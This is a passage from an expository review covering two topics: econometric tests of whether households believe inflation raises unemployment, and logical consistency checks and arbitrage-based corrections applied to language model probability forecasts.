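where w stands for shocks that nobody can predict. The matrix A, the actual law of motion, contains four coefficients. The two on its diagonal give the share of each variable that lasts into the next quarter, and the two off the diagonal give the effect of each variable on the other. Households forecast with their perceived law of motion, Â, which may differ from A. If the off-diagonal entries of Â are zero, the matrix is diagonal, and the household sees no link from either variable to the other's future.

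Households never observe L(t) exactly. They receive signals:

s(t) = G L(t) + noise

The signal matrix G gives how strongly each signal reflects each variable, and it is diagonal if each signal reflects only one variable. The noise covariance matrix R gives how noisy each signal is and whether errors in different signals tend to go in the same direction. Part of the noise is personal, such as a shopper's unlucky run of expensive purchases, and part is common to everyone, such as a misleading headline.

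A household then decides how far to trust each signal it hears. It weights the surprising part of the signal by the Kalman gain, K, which it chooses to minimize its expected squared error. Suppose it thought inflation was 3 points above average, then hears a report of 5 points above, and considers the two equally reliable. The gain is 0.5, so its new estimate is 4. If it believes that 0.8 of the gap from average persists into the next quarter, it forecasts 3.2 points above average for that quarter.

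Write F(t) for the forecast of L(t) made a quarter earlier. The same procedure with two variables is

F(t+1) = Â[F(t) + K(s(t) − G F(t))]

Now let e(t) = L(t) − F(t) be the forecast error. Replacing s(t) with G L(t) + noise, and F(t) with L(t) − e(t), turns the forecast into

F(t+1) = Â L(t) − Â(I − KG)e(t) + ÂK × noise

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Subtracting this forecast from the outcome gives the equation behind the test:

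e(t+1) = Â(I − KG)e(t) + (A − Â)L(t) + w(t+1) − ÂK × noise

The matrix I − KG determines how much of the old error remains after the new signals, and Â determines how much of that remainder persists into the next quarter. In the one-variable example, half of the error remains and 0.8 of that persists, so a 1-point error this quarter leads to a 0.4-point error next quarter.

A researcher can estimate Â(I − KG) by averaging the errors across households, which removes the personal noise, and then regressing this quarter's average errors on last quarter's, with the actual values L(t) as controls. The actual law A appears only in the term that the controls absorb, so the researcher can learn about Â without knowing A.

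### What each explanation predicts

The diagonal entries of Â(I − KG) measure how much errors in each variable persist. Hou and Wang's test depends on the two off-diagonal entries, or cross-coefficients, which measure how an inflation error predicts the next unemployment error and vice versa.

With perfect information, KG equals I and the whole matrix is zero whatever the household believes, so the test can't detect a link between the variables in Â. For the other cases, suppose a household believes that 0.8 of each variable persists. Before any news, its uncertainty about each variable has a variance of 1, and each signal has a noise variance of 1.

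If the household receives separate signals with unrelated noise and has a diagonal Â, errors persist but don't cross over. Both cross-coefficients are zero.

In the next case, the household sees only one signal, the sum of inflation and the change in unemployment, plus noise. When inflation turns out 1 point higher than expected and unemployment is as expected, the household can't tell which has risen, so it raises its estimate of each by a third of a point. It still underestimates inflation, but now overestimates unemployment. An inflation error in one direction therefore goes with a later unemployment error in the opposite direction, and both cross-coefficients are −0.27.

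Correlated noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the signals are separate but their noises have a covariance of 0.5, and the household knows this. If it hears a high figure for inflation and an ordinary one for unemployment, it suspects that noise has pushed both figures up and concludes that true unemployment is probably a little below the reported figure. If inflation really has risen alone, the household underestimates both variables, and both cross-coefficients are +0.11.

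In the final case, the household again receives separate signals with unrelated noise, but it believes that each point of inflation adds 0.2 points to the next quarter's change in unemployment. Half of a one-point inflation error remains after the new signal, and the belief turns it into an unemployment error of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 points. An unemployment error does not cause an inflation error.

| Explanation | Inflation error to later unemployment error | Unemployment error to later inflation error |
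|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 0 | 0 |
| Separate signals, no perceived link | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed signal | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Correlated noise | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Belief that inflation raises unemployment | +0.10 | 0 |

The pattern in the table is general. Hou and Wang prove that if Â is diagonal, the cross-coefficients are either both zero or of the same sign. Suppose Σ, the covariance matrix of the household's uncertainty before it receives new signals, is also diagonal. Then KG equals Σ times a symmetric matrix whose off-diagonal entries both equal v. The cross-coefficients are −a₁σ₁²v and −a₂σ₂²v, where the a's are the perceived persistences and the σ²'s are the variances in Σ. The persistences and variances are all positive, so both cross-coefficients have the opposite sign to v, or are zero if v is zero.

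If the cross-coefficients have opposite signs, or if only one of them is zero, signals alone can't explain the pattern and Â must contain a link. Hou and Wang call this the joint-learning test. When the signals are separate and their noises are unrelated, each cross-coefficient also has the same sign as the corresponding entry of Â, so the test also shows the direction of the perceived link.

### What the surveys show

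Respondents to the Michigan survey say only whether they expect unemployment to rise, fall or stay the same, so Hou and Wang convert the shares giving each answer into an average forecast. They assume that individual expectations follow a bell curve and that people answer "the same" when they expect a change smaller than some threshold. With a threshold of half a percentage point either way, for example, 40% answering "rise" and 20% answering "fall" imply an average expected increase of 0.27 points. The threshold can't be determined from the survey, so they use the professional forecasts to set the scale. When they applied the method to inflation, for which people also gave numerical forecasts, the converted series had a correlation of 0.95 with the series based on those numbers.

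The forecasts also look a year ahead, but the survey data are quarterly, so consecutive forecasts overlap by three quarters. Hou and Wang derive a version of the equation for overlapping forecasts, with extra controls for what happened in those quarters. The estimated cross-coefficients are below, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample | Group | Inflation error to later unemployment error | Unemployment error to later inflation error |
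|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2023 | Households | 0.13 (0.033) | −0.11 (0.076) |
| 1984–2023 | Professionals | 0.05 (0.034) | 0.19 (0.117) |
| 1981–2018 | Households | 0.11 (0.039) | −0.14 (0.087) |
| 1981–2018 | Professionals | 0.04 (0.024) | −0.28 (0.200) |
| 1990–2018 | Households | 0.21 (0.063) | −0.02 (0.095) |
| 1990–2018 | Professionals | 0.06 (0.049) | −0.08 (0.199) |

When households predict too much inflation, they later predict too much unemployment. The reverse link is negative in every sample, so when they predict too much unemployment, they later predict too little inflation. Hou and Wang conclude from the opposite signs that households have a subjective model in which inflation raises unemployment. Professionals show neither link clearly, but the two groups differ less sharply than the significance levels suggest. In the longest sample, the coefficient linking inflation errors to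 later unemployment errors is 0.13 for households and 0.05 for professionals. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.05.

### How much the signs can prove

The positive coefficient from inflation errors to unemployment errors is well supported, but it doesn't rule out a shared signal. Hou and Wang write that both cross-coefficients would be negative if pessimism were the only distortion. That is right for a mixed signal, but they also describe pessimism as positively correlated noise, which their proof shows makes both coefficients positive. To rule out that kind of pessimism, they need the coefficient from unemployment errors to inflation errors to be zero or negative.

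The estimate of −0.11 isn't precise enough to establish this. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.04, so the true value could be slightly positive. Correlated noise could also produce such a value, because it requires the cross-coefficients to have the same sign but not the same size. If households think both variables are equally persistent, the ratio of the coefficients equals the ratio of their prior variances. If their prior variance for unemployment were also four times that for inflation, a coefficient of 0.13 in one direction would imply about 0.03 in the other. In the 1990–2018 sample, where the first coefficient is largest, the second is −0.02, and its interval extends to 0.17.

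Such an estimate can arise by chance. In one simulation, Hou and Wang generated data of about the same length as the survey from forecasters who learned about each variable separately. Both true cross-coefficients were therefore zero, but the regression estimated one of them at −0.14.

The proof also requires Σ to be diagonal, meaning that before new signals arrive, a household's errors about inflation are uncorrelated with its errors about unemployment. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the explanations the test is supposed to exclude. A household that has just received two reports with correlated noise is likely to be wrong about both variables in the same direction, and it starts the next quarter with that correlation. Shocks that can raise both variables at once, such as a jump in oil prices, have the same effect.

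Without this assumption, opposite signs can appear even when Â is diagonal. Suppose a household believes that 0.8 of each variable persists and that neither affects the other's future. Its priors have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The noise in its signals has a variance of 4 for inflation and 1 for unemployment, with a covariance of 1. The formula then gives a coefficient of +0.05 from inflation errors to unemployment errors and −0.10 in the other direction, so this household would look like one that believes inflation raises unemployment. Hou and Wang regard correlated priors as similar to a subjective model. But such a household may well believe that the two variables tend to rise together without believing that higher inflation today means more unemployment later.

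### Estimating the perceived law directly

Hou and Wang acknowledge the problem with priors and offer a second method that avoids it. Rearranging the updating rule gives

F(t+1) = Â(I − KG)F(t) + ÂKG L(t) + ÂK × noise

The two coefficient matrices add up to Â, whatever K and G are. So a researcher can regress the average forecast on the previous forecast and the latest actual values, add the coefficients, and read off the perceived law. Estimating A from the outcomes at the same time allows a direct comparison. For the effect of inflation on the next quarter's change in unemployment, the results are:

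| Group and sample | Perceived effect | Actual effect | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, 1984–2023 | 0.137 (0.044) | 0.034 (0.042) | 0.057 |
| Households, 1984–2019 | 0.189 (0.057) | 0.062 (0.022) | 0.018 |
| Households, 1990–2018 | 0.271 (0.064) | 0.059 (0.031) | 0.001 |
| Professionals, 1984–2023 | 0.040 (0.035) | 0.014 (0.041) | 0.293 |

The perceived effect of 0.137 is about three standard errors from zero, which is better evidence of a perceived link than the opposite signs are. The evidence that households are mistaken is weaker in the main sample. Hou and Wang say they can easily reject equality of the perceived and actual effects at the 5% level, but the one-sided p-value in their table is 0.057. Leaving out the pandemic years makes the gap clearer. It also makes the actual effect significantly positive in the sample that ends in 2019, so households may be exaggerating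 a real pattern. The gap remains in the pre-pandemic samples when Hou and Wang allow expectations to influence outcomes.

The size of the gap depends on the method used to convert the unemployment answers into numbers. Stretching the scale of the unemployment forecasts multiplies the perceived effect by the same factor but doesn't change the actual effect. If the conversion made the forecasts vary by a third too much, a true perceived effect of 0.103 would appear as 0.137. But the choice of scale can't create a link where none exists, so the sign of the perceived effect is more reliable than its size.

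Households might also reasonably expect unemployment to rise after inflation, because central banks raise interest rates to fight inflation and higher rates can reduce employment. If households judged this correctly, Â would match A, because the actual law already includes the central bank's response. This reasoning would create a gap only if they overestimated that response or its effect on employment. Hou and Wang don't include interest rates in the model and treat Â as a summary of all such beliefs. Â is a forecasting rule that a household could follow because it thinks inflation destroys jobs or because it has noticed that bad times often begin with rising prices.

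### A general mood

Alternatively, people may hold no particular view about inflation and unemployment and answer every question according to how they feel about the economy. Kamdar and Ray provide the strongest evidence for this. They calculated the single scale that best summarises answers to fifteen questions in the Michigan survey, on topics including personal finances, business conditions, government policy and whether it is a good time to buy a car. This scale accounted for 82% of the variation, and people at the optimistic end expected less unemployment and less inflation. In a similar analysis of professionals, the best single scale accounted for only about 35%.

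The choice of questions may explain part of this. Ten of the fifteen ask for a verdict, such as whether times will be good or bad, and a person's mood could easily affect all ten. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, asked Americans for numbers instead, including expected stock returns, house prices, inflation, interest rates, wage growth and the chance of losing their job. They surveyed about 1,000 people in July 2025 and about 1,000 in January 2026, 600 of whom had also answered the first survey. They needed three factors to summarise the answers, and these explained 53% of the variation. Inflation and interest rates belonged to one factor, and wages and job prospects to another.

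Mood still matters in their results. When they sorted people into three types by their economic expectations, the group they call General Pessimists scored at the 41st percentile on a separate measure of psychological optimism, and the two optimistic groups scored at about the 56th. But a single mood doesn't explain who expects inflation:

| Type | Share of people | Expected inflation | Chance of keeping one's job |
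|---|---|---|---|
| General Pessimists | 37% | 4.1% | 68% |
| Asset Optimists | 21% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Human Capital Optimists | 42% | 3.4% | 87% |

The highest inflation forecasts come from people who are optimistic about shares and houses. Across all respondents, expected inflation and confidence in keeping one's job have a correlation of only −0.17. Choukhmane and Earnest asked about people's own jobs, not national unemployment, so their survey doesn't directly test the household puzzle. It does show that a single scale of optimism is too simple to summarize household forecasts.

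A lasting mood would still bias the joint-learning test, which treats the noise that all households share as new each quarter. If pessimism persists, last quarter's errors help predict this quarter's mood, and both cross-coefficients would tend to be positive even if households never linked inflation to unemployment. Lasting pessimism is a serious possibility, since *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models* (Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, 2025) bases a theory of household forecasts on waves of pessimism and optimism.

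### Which news moves which forecast

The Michigan survey asks people what economic news they have heard recently, and Hou and Wang compared the same people's answers across interviews. When people reported bad news about inflation, they raised their inflation forecasts by 0.43 points and became more likely to expect rising unemployment. Bad news about employment had a larger effect on unemployment expectations but no significant effect on inflation forecasts. This asymmetry fits a belief that inflation leads to higher unemployment. If mood were the whole explanation, either kind of bad news should raise both forecasts.

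The strength of the link between the two forecasts also varied with the news people had heard. Among those who reported no news about inflation, jobs or interest rates, people who expected unemployment to rise forecast inflation 0.36 points higher. This difference was twice as large among people who reported bad inflation news, and only 0.16 points among those who reported bad employment news. But the link was also stronger among people who reported vaguely that times were bad, which would also happen if a general mood affected both forecasts.

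Evidence from official announcements is harder to fit with a one-way link. In *What Determines Household Expectations?*, Mitra and Singh (2025) compared answers to the Michigan survey from the week before and the week after unemployment and consumer price figures were released. Unemployment surprises moved households' inflation expectations at least as much as inflation surprises did. When surprises were measured against professional forecasts, only the unemployment figures had a significant effect overall. Mitra and Singh suggest that households use unemployment as a guide to the state of the whole economy, which would make it a shared signal. The two studies measure different things, and the announcement evidence is harder to dismiss because the timing of an official release has nothing to do with people's mood, whereas people choose which news to mention in an interview.

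Newspapers could give households a shared signal about inflation and unemployment or a shared model of how the two are related. Hou and Wang analysed about 150,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2022 and found that coverage of inflation and coverage of unemployment don't rise and fall together, so a common flow of news is unlikely to explain the correlation in forecasts. However, articles are more likely to mention both topics when inflation is high, though not when unemployment is high. Readers could learn from this to associate inflation with job losses, and so could a language model trained on the same articles.

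### Shared signal or shared model

Kamdar and Ray show that households could link inflation and unemployment even if they understood the economy perfectly. In their theory, following the news takes effort, so households that live on their wages follow only the news that matters most for their decisions, which is news about supply shocks. These shocks, such as rising production costs, raise prices and reduce output together. A fall in demand also reduces output, but it lowers prices, so these households lose less. They know what a demand shock would do, but because they mostly follow supply shocks, they rarely think they are seeing one. They therefore take signs of inflation to mean that a supply-driven recession is coming.

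In Hou and Wang's terms, such a household has an unusual signal matrix G and a correct Â. Their comparison of Â with A therefore tests this theory more directly than the signs of the cross-coefficients do, and the difference between the two matrices outside the pandemic years is evidence against it. This conclusion assumes that inflation and unemployment are enough to describe the state of the economy. If households also follow oil prices or interest rates, the inflation coefficients in the two-variable regression may reflect their response to those variables.

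Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households to explain the recent surge in inflation in their own words, and drew each explanation as a diagram of causes and effects. Households emphasised supply more than demand. This is compatible with both accounts, since households might pay more attention to supply, as Kamdar and Ray suggest, or might believe that inflation generally comes with a weak economy.

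Telling people the cause of a rise in inflation would help separate the two explanations. Suppose households learn that prices are rising because consumers are spending more. Those that understand the economy but usually think about supply should now expect unemployment to fall, while those that apply the rule that inflation brings unemployment whatever the cause should still expect it to rise. Past forecasts can't reliably separate the explanations because researchers don't know which cause each household had in mind, so economists have also asked people directly about hypothetical shocks.

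## Logical checks on language model forecasts, and consistency imposed afterwards

A language model will answer thousands of hypothetical survey questions, more than any person would, each in a fresh conversation. Researchers have used this to check whether models' answers obey logical restrictions. These restrictions don't depend on a theory of the economy, so the main risk in testing them is that two questions aren't related in quite the way the tester intended.

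### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, began with the difficulty of finding mistakes in AI systems that outperform people, when no human can tell whether an answer is right. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. But rotating a board with no pawns on it leaves both players' chances unchanged, so if the program's evaluations before and after differ, at least one must be wrong. Occasionally they were far apart, and in one case rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69%.

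They applied the same idea to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One check compared the probabilities of an event and its opposite, and another compared forecasts for different wordings of the same question. A third used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the world record for the 100 metres, and a fourth used Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they were off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, where the share of strong violations fell from 68.6% to 58.8%. Random variation between runs didn't explain much of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the same question instead of rewording it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

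Each check had its own measure of inconsistency, so scores from different checks couldn't be added or compared. The measure for opposites also treated all gaps of the same size alike. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, and so do probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair is the more serious mistake, because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second puts that chance at 1%.

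### From one question to ten checks

Paleka and colleagues built a larger set of checks with a common scale. They start from a base question, such as whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028. GPT-4o then writes the related questions, including the detailed rules for settling them. For checks that combine two base questions, it first rates how sensible the combination is, which removes odd ones such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest. In a separate call, GPT-4o rejects sets whose questions don't have the intended logical relationship. The forecaster being tested answers each remaining question separately, and a program scores the answers together.

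The ten checks, with A, B and C standing for events, are:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
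| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The negation check needs two questions of which exactly one must resolve to yes. Fluri and colleagues, for instance, asked whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 and whether they will make up half or less. If the second question were about "less than half", an even split would resolve both to no, so a consistent forecaster could give probabilities that add up to slightly less than 1.

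The conditional check compares the answers to three questions, which ask for the probability of one event, the probability of a second event if the first happens, and the probability of both. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to an interest rate cut by June and 0.4 to a recession if the cut happens. A cut happens in half of the possible futures, and a recession happens in 40% of those, so the probability of both must be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A forecaster who says 0.3 is inconsistent. If the cut doesn't happen, the conditional question has no answer, and any bet on it is void.

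The expected evidence check compares a forecast with the forecasts the same forecaster would make after learning something else. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to a fall in house prices, 0.5 to a recession if they fall, and 0.2 to a recession if they don't. The overall probability of a recession must then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38. That probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.5 however likely house prices are to fall. These questions name the event that might matter, but the same rule holds for causes that no question mentions.

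### Scoring a violation by the profit it allows

To put all ten checks on one scale, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market. The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee over the whole set of related questions. They make trading move the price, because otherwise the trader could repeat a winning bet forever, and even the smallest inconsistency would be worth an unlimited amount. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p gains ln p − ln a if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't, where either amount can be negative.

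For the negation check, let a be the probability of an event and b the probability of its opposite. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is

if the event happens: ln p − ln a + ln p − ln(1 − b)

if it doesn't happen: ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) + ln(1 − p) − ln b

A higher p raises the first profit and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

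p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

Putting this value of p back into either profit gives the score:

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, then

V = −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3) = −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.010

The trader moves the prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first question and gains 0.1167 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The profit is about 0.010 either way.

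Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the pass threshold, so this pair just fails. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057, more than five times as much, although its sum differs from 1 by the same amount. Near 0.5, the score grows with the square of the gap, so small gaps have very little effect. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% probability that someone who isn't a Democrat would win. This pair is incoherent, but it scores only 0.0025 and passes.

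The conditional check has a similar formula. If x is P(A) × P(B given A) and y is the forecast for both events, then

V = −2 ln[√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y))]

This is also the score for giving probabilities x and y to two wordings of one question. In the example of the rate cut and the recession, x is 0.2 and y is 0.3, so the score is about 0.013 and the forecaster fails the check. For most of the other checks, a program has to find the best bets numerically. Each calculation covers only one small set of questions, whereas Andrews and Sarkar search a whole panel of forecasts for a guaranteed loss.

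### A score that allows for sampling error

Paleka and colleagues' second score, the frequentist score, is based on an imaginary forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world. To estimate a probability, this forecaster runs the simulator n times and reports the share of runs in which the event happened. Its estimate for an event with true probability p has variance p(1 − p)/n. If the forecaster runs a new batch of simulations for each question, its answers will be slightly inconsistent even though they all come from the same model of the world.

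For the negation check, the score divides the gap by the size of the sampling error to be expected:

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues set n at 400, so an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. They allow 2.58 standard errors, which covers 99% of random errors in a two-sided test, so the threshold is 2.58/√400 = 0.129. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail.

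The number 400 sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of how noisy any actual language model is. A model that used one consistent representation of the world would often fail if its answers were as noisy as estimates from only 50 simulations.

### What the 2024 models did

The main experiment used questions that had already resolved, so Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated 2,621 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

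They tested fifteen forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some gave only a number and others reasoned first. All except o1-preview answered 500 sets of questions for each check, or 5,000 in total. Because o1-preview was expensive to run, it answered 50 sets per check.

Even o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, often failed the checks. The table shows how often it exceeded the arbitrage threshold on the platform questions, and the correlation across forecasters between each check's average arbitrage score and the Brier score. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column, derived from the rules above, shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to every question.

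| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| And-or | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| But | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
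| Conditional | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Double conditional | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | fails |

The two conditional checks are the best guides to accuracy. Negation looks useful on the platform questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent about opposites tended to be less accurate. This may be because a model that stays close to 50% whenever it is unsure will do well on negation and expected evidence (see the last column) without being very accurate. It will do badly on the conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that a constant 50% fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern is less clear on the platform questions, where the "but" check has a correlation of only 0.20, though this rises to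 0.67 with the frequentist score.

All of these correlations are imprecise. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than a constant 50%, so at most fourteen remained. Even if the fourteen were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.05 to 0.81, and they aren't independent, since several use the same underlying model. General ability also explains part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test that doesn't measure consistency, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The correlations for the combined arbitrage score were only slightly higher, though those for the combined frequentist score reached 0.85 and 0.66.

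### Newer models on the same checks

These models all date from 2024, and forecasting systems have improved greatly since then. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, ran the ten checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in April 2025, and on OpenForecaster-8B, a version they had trained to forecast. The training used about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus, and rewarded the model for accuracy and well-judged confidence. It included no reward for consistency. They used the questions that resolve by 2028, on which Paleka and colleagues had already tested GPT-4o. The average arbitrage scores were:

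| Check | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | OpenForecaster-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| And | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Conditional | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Expected evidence | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| All ten | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Training for accuracy reduced violations by 15% overall but made the negation score worse by almost half. (The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, which its full table of results doesn't support.) By the frequentist score, the overall improvement was only 4%. So a model can get better at forecasting, and at most of these checks, while its answers to opposite questions become less consistent.

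Larger models with access to news are inconsistent too. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, a search tool and asked it about events in 2026. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by a root mean square of about 0.22. For complete sets of three or more alternatives, the difference was 0.47.

Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much of this inconsistency is random. They ran the forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers. If the runs are independent, this should cut the random part of the squared error by 90% and leave the rest unchanged. For opposites, the squared error fell by 76%, which implies that about 85% of it was random variation between runs. For complete sets of alternatives, it fell by only 21%, which implies that about a quarter was random.

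Most of GPT-5.1's inconsistency about opposites could come from slight differences in how it searches and reasons each time, even if it uses a single model of the world. Its answers about sets of alternatives are harder to explain this way. Even after averaging ten runs, the probabilities in a set typically added up to 0.42 more or less than 1, so GPT-5.1 must have been consistently giving the alternatives too much or too little probability.

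### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

The trader's calculation also produces a corrected forecast. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which are coherent. Paleka and colleagues used this calculation to build ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes related questions, gets an answer to each from an ordinary forecaster, finds the trader's best prices, and returns the new price for the original question.

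ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. For the first question, ArbitrageForecaster combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the second, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. Applying the method to its own output brings the answers closer together, but the cost grows quickly. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and repeating this to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. The experiments therefore used only a few checks.

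The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds of correction. The middle columns show average arbitrage scores, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Corrected using | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
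| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each version improved on the check it used. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other checks. Correcting for negation made both accuracy and the conditional score clearly worse, while the other two versions were slightly more accurate than the original forecaster. The version that used the expected-evidence check improved its average score on all ten checks. These results come from one model, and combining answers to several questions may help simply by averaging out random errors.

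The failure with negation is possible even though the trader's profit is guaranteed, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the corrected answers, and that one can be worse than the answer it replaces. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the arbitrage score as a guaranteed improvement in the forecaster's performance. This is correct for the set of questions as a whole, since the corrected answers must have a better total score on the logarithmic scale that sets the trader's profit.

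Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 and its opposite a probability of 0.3, and a consistency correction changes these to 0.433 and 0.567. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.19 for the opposite but rises from 0.04 to 0.19 for the event. The total error falls, but anyone who wanted a forecast of the event itself gets a less accurate one.

This will happen often if models answer negated questions less accurately, and some evidence suggests they do. In Yuan and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. A consistent forecaster would have the same score on both. The correction may also have moved GPT-4o mini's answers towards 50%, as in this example. That would explain why the paraphrase and expected evidence scores improved along with negation while the conditional score got worse.

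### Reconciling forecasts with their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues argue that a system needs the forecaster's reasons for each answer to determine which of two conflicting answers to change. Their system generates about six related questions for each original one, including its opposite, the other outcomes in a complete set of alternatives, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 with search answers every question separately and gives its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons and produces a new probability for each question.

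They trained the smaller model on earlier questions, giving roughly equal weight to its Brier score, its violations of the logical restrictions, and how far its forecasts were from the first ones. They then tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after both models' training cutoffs. The Brier score on the original questions fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for complete sets of alternatives and 83% for chains.

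They compared this with several simpler methods and with versions of their system that each lacked one component. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's first forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Sums" combines opposites and complete sets of alternatives.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: sums | Violations: chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
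| Smallest change that satisfies the rules | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the probabilities and rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model with ten runs of the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

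The third method, projection, finds the coherent forecasts closest to the original ones. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. Because the outcomes always obey the logical restrictions, projection can never increase the total squared error over a set of questions. If the candidate loses, for instance, the total falls from 0.410 to 0.405. But the squared error on the 1% question rises from 0.16 to 0.20, because projection moves both forecasts equally, regardless of which was better. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy only on the original question in each set, where projection improved it by just 2.8%.

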